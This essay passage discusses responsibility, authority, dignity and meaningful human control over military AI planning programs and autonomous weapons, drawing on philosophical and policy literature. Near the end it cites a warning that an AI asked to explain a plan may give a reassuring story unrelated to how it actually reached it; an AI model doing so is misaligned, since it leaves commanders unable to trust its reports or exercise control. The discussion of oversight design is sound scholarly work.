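The law has long dealt with people who cause harm by directing others. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, from the think tank IEET, suggests that the same legal doctrines could cover machines. For example, an officer can be guilty if she knew or should have known that her troops were about to commit crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop them. This doctrine is an imperfect fit for machines because it depends on a subordinate having committed a crime, which a program can't legally do, but legislators could write a version for software.

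Designers can answer for negligence, such as hiding a known fault or skipping a test. A state can investigate, pay compensation and take the program out of service, even if no individual did anything wrong. But a state can't go to prison, and families may not accept a ministry's payment as an admission of guilt.

Whether this is enough depends on what responsibility is for. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. In the test case, an inquiry could explain the deaths to the public, and the navy could make named officers responsible for preventing more. There might still be nobody who deserves punishment, but that is also true of many accidents that people cause. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but he objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to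 hold anyone responsible.

Some philosophers reject an earlier step in the argument. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) calls it incoherent to say that a machine makes genuine decisions but isn't responsible for them. Either the machine is responsible, or it doesn't really decide and is a tool for which the people behind it are responsible. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a good reply, because children do seem to be neither tools nor fully responsible agents. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) hold that responsibility isn't the crucial moral question, and their defence of such weapons doesn't rest simply on the number of lives saved.

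Adding a human reviewer doesn't automatically settle who is responsible. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose computer turns radar data into icons for friends and enemies. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on the icons, and it is unclear how far he is responsible if one is wrong. An officer is in much the same position when she approves a plan from a program that has far more information than she does.

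### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people may blame her anyway. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on a person who had little control over the system that failed. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

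One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The safety systems started as planned, but a relief valve jammed open and water drained out. The operators could not read a crucial water level directly and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the plant's filters. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but thinks the story left out the people who had created the conditions for them.

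An officer who approves the program's plans could be blamed whether she accepts or rejects them. If she approves one that kills 40 people, investigators will ask why she didn't stop it. If she rejects one and the plan her staff writes instead fails, they will ask why she overruled a program that succeeds 90 percent of the time. A navy might even want her in the loop so that it can blame her, since ending a captain's career is easier than cancelling a billion-dollar program.

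Matching responsibility to control would be fairer. The admiral who decided to use the program for this kind of operation, the official who set the acceptable losses and the company that tested the software would each answer for their own part. That requires a record of who decided what, made before anything goes wrong.

### The right to choose

An officer's authority to order people to risk their lives comes from the state, not from being the best planner available. A retired admiral can't send a fleet to sea, even if he is much more capable than the serving admiral. Likewise, an excellent record doesn't give a program the right to command.

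The record also omits some of the tradeoffs a government has to make. Suppose the program saves civilians partly by taking more risks with the navy's own crews, and loses 25 sailors in every hundred operations where human staffs lose 10. Total deaths fall from 40 to 37, but 15 more sailors die so that 18 more civilians live. Many governments would refuse that trade and some would accept it. Choosing requires what Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgment, which the figures can't replace. A program might correctly predict what voters would choose, but the voters still wouldn't have agreed to it.

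In *The human firewall* (2026), a paper from the consultancy Nous Group, Baines proposes that AI handle speed, scale and sensing while people keep control of intent, proportionality and escalation. Baines argues that in a democracy, military power itself depends on legal authority and public consent. The paper doesn't test this division of labor, and the two roles are hard to separate in practice. For example, an officer can't judge whether civilian deaths would be excessive without a prediction of how many to expect.

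None of this requires a person to approve each action. Governments have always let generals decide within limits, and an officer can limit a program in the same way, as with the two-hour order to the drones guarding the drifting ship. The limits on a planning program could include a maximum number of expected civilian deaths.

The program would then have to come back to her when a plan exceeded those limits. Annett and Giordano propose mandatory human approval at set thresholds of escalation, with logs that investigators can check. This could also make review more careful. An officer with 50 hours to review a hundred plans has half an hour for each, but if she only has to review the six that cross a threshold, she has more than eight hours for each.

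The argument from authority therefore supports human control over aims and limits more strongly than it supports human approval of every plan. But the limits have to cover what matters. If nobody thought to forbid attacks on a dam that supplies a city with water, such an attack might go ahead without a person approving it.

### Death by algorithm

An argument from dignity could require a human decision about each death, however good the machine's record is. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), an International Committee of the Red Cross blog post, quotes the former UN investigator Christof Heyns, who said that using unmanned systems to deliver force in policing was an "affront to human dignity". *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* urges campaigners to put such arguments first. Better technology might solve the problem of civilian deaths, but it can't turn a machine's decision into a human one.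 The argument also covers enemy soldiers, whom the table of results left out.

It is less clear why a machine's decision would violate anyone's dignity. Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even in war, people must treat those they attack as persons and not just as part of a situation. A soldier who recognizes a civilian and holds fire is respecting that person. If a machine makes the choice, it seems that nobody has considered whether this particular person should live or die.

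Sparrow raises a serious objection to his own argument. The machine may be a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the target and the officer who launched it. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates probably doesn't know whom it will kill either, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If using those weapons is compatible with respect for the target, using an autonomous one might be too.

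Sparrow replies that respect depends partly on shared customs. Mutilating a corpse causes no suffering, but people regard it as a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. He thinks public revulsion at killer robots shows that using them expresses a similar contempt. Such revulsion is a weak basis for a permanent rule, since it could fade if people came to see these weapons as the safer choice.

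*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that those who want a ban need a feature that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that is always incompatible with dignity, and they haven't agreed on one. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, Sharkey (2019) concludes that these weapons can violate dignity but aren't unique in this, and that opponents shouldn't rely on dignity alone.

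Anyone who takes the dignity argument seriously should want more than a person's formal approval of a program's plan. If a pilot sees the target and is free to refuse, a person still makes the last decision. But if an officer approves 300 sets of coordinates at once, the people at those locations seem to get no more respect than if the program had decided alone.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the most detailed account of what human control requires in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop isn't enough, because a person can press a button without the information or options to do anything else. They set two further conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

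Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on them, so its behavior would change if those reasons or facts changed. One example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It did very well, but only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

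The planning program could have a similar flaw. Suppose it kills few civilians only because it has learned to attack at night, when the docks are usually empty, and it doesn't respond to the presence of people. It would have an excellent record, but it would still attack on a night when refugees were sleeping there. To establish tracking, the navy would have to change one fact at a time, such as adding a hospital or a white flag, and see whether the plan changed for the right reason.

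Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her accountable for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which everyone means well but nobody has meaningful control. The programmers know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

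A commander's earlier choices about a program can make her responsible for attacks she did not individually approve. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to make decisions at the moment of a crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt, however, that following existing military procedures is enough to make commanders responsible, because they may not understand the systems well enough to make such choices about them.

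In the test case, an officer who glances at each plan for ten seconds would not meet the tracing condition, so the condition would fail unless someone else met it. An admiral who spent months testing the program, learned where it fails and set its limits could meet the condition without seeing every plan. Neither condition guarantees good behavior, because a commander can have full control of an indiscriminate weapon and knowingly use it for an unlawful attack. The account also leaves open how much of a plan someone has to understand.

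### Plans that nobody understands

A program that plans much better than people will sometimes propose plans that look wrong to them. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) compares this to the Vicksburg campaign of 1863, in the American Civil War. General Ulysses Grant planned to leave his supply lines and march deep into enemy territory to attack the city from behind. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster but followed orders, and Vicksburg fell. The paper also cites Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought the move was a mistake, but it proved pivotal.

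Hill and Blair argue that the more creative a plan is, the harder it will be for a commander to understand. They say asking the AI to explain may not help, because it can produce a reassuring story that has little to do with how it reached the plan.

Creative plans aren't always hard to follow, though the warning about explanations is sound. It can take a genius to find a mathematical proof that a student can check. A war plan is harder to check because its success depends on the enemy, but a commander can still ask what has to be true for it to work, what the first sign of failure would be, and how much she could lose. She can check some of those answers without knowing how the program found the plan.

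Vicksburg is also an awkward comparison because Grant had both the authority and the understanding, and Sherman only had to obey. The commander in the test case has authority over a plan she doesn't understand, so she is closer to President Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln feared that part of Grant's march was a mistake but let him continue, and later wrote to him that Grant had been right. Lincoln trusted a general who could explain himself and whom he could dismiss.

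Hill and Blair's solution comes from artillery, where crews fire only after independent calculations agree. They propose giving several separately built AIs the same problem and bringing in a human when the answers conflict. A firing calculation has one right answer, but a mission may have many good plans, so a conflict doesn't show that any of them is wrong. If one AI is much better than the others, its best plans may be the ones that conflict with theirs most often. AIs trained in similar ways may also share a blind spot, as the Go programs did, so having the others attack one AI's plan would probably be more useful than comparing answers.

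The program's overall record is also a poor guide to its strangest plans. If only five of the hundred were this unusual and four of them worked, the commander has little evidence about the next one. If that plan risks a few drones, she can try it and learn from the result. If she could lose the fleet, she can reasonably refuse the plan and still use the program for ordinary operations.
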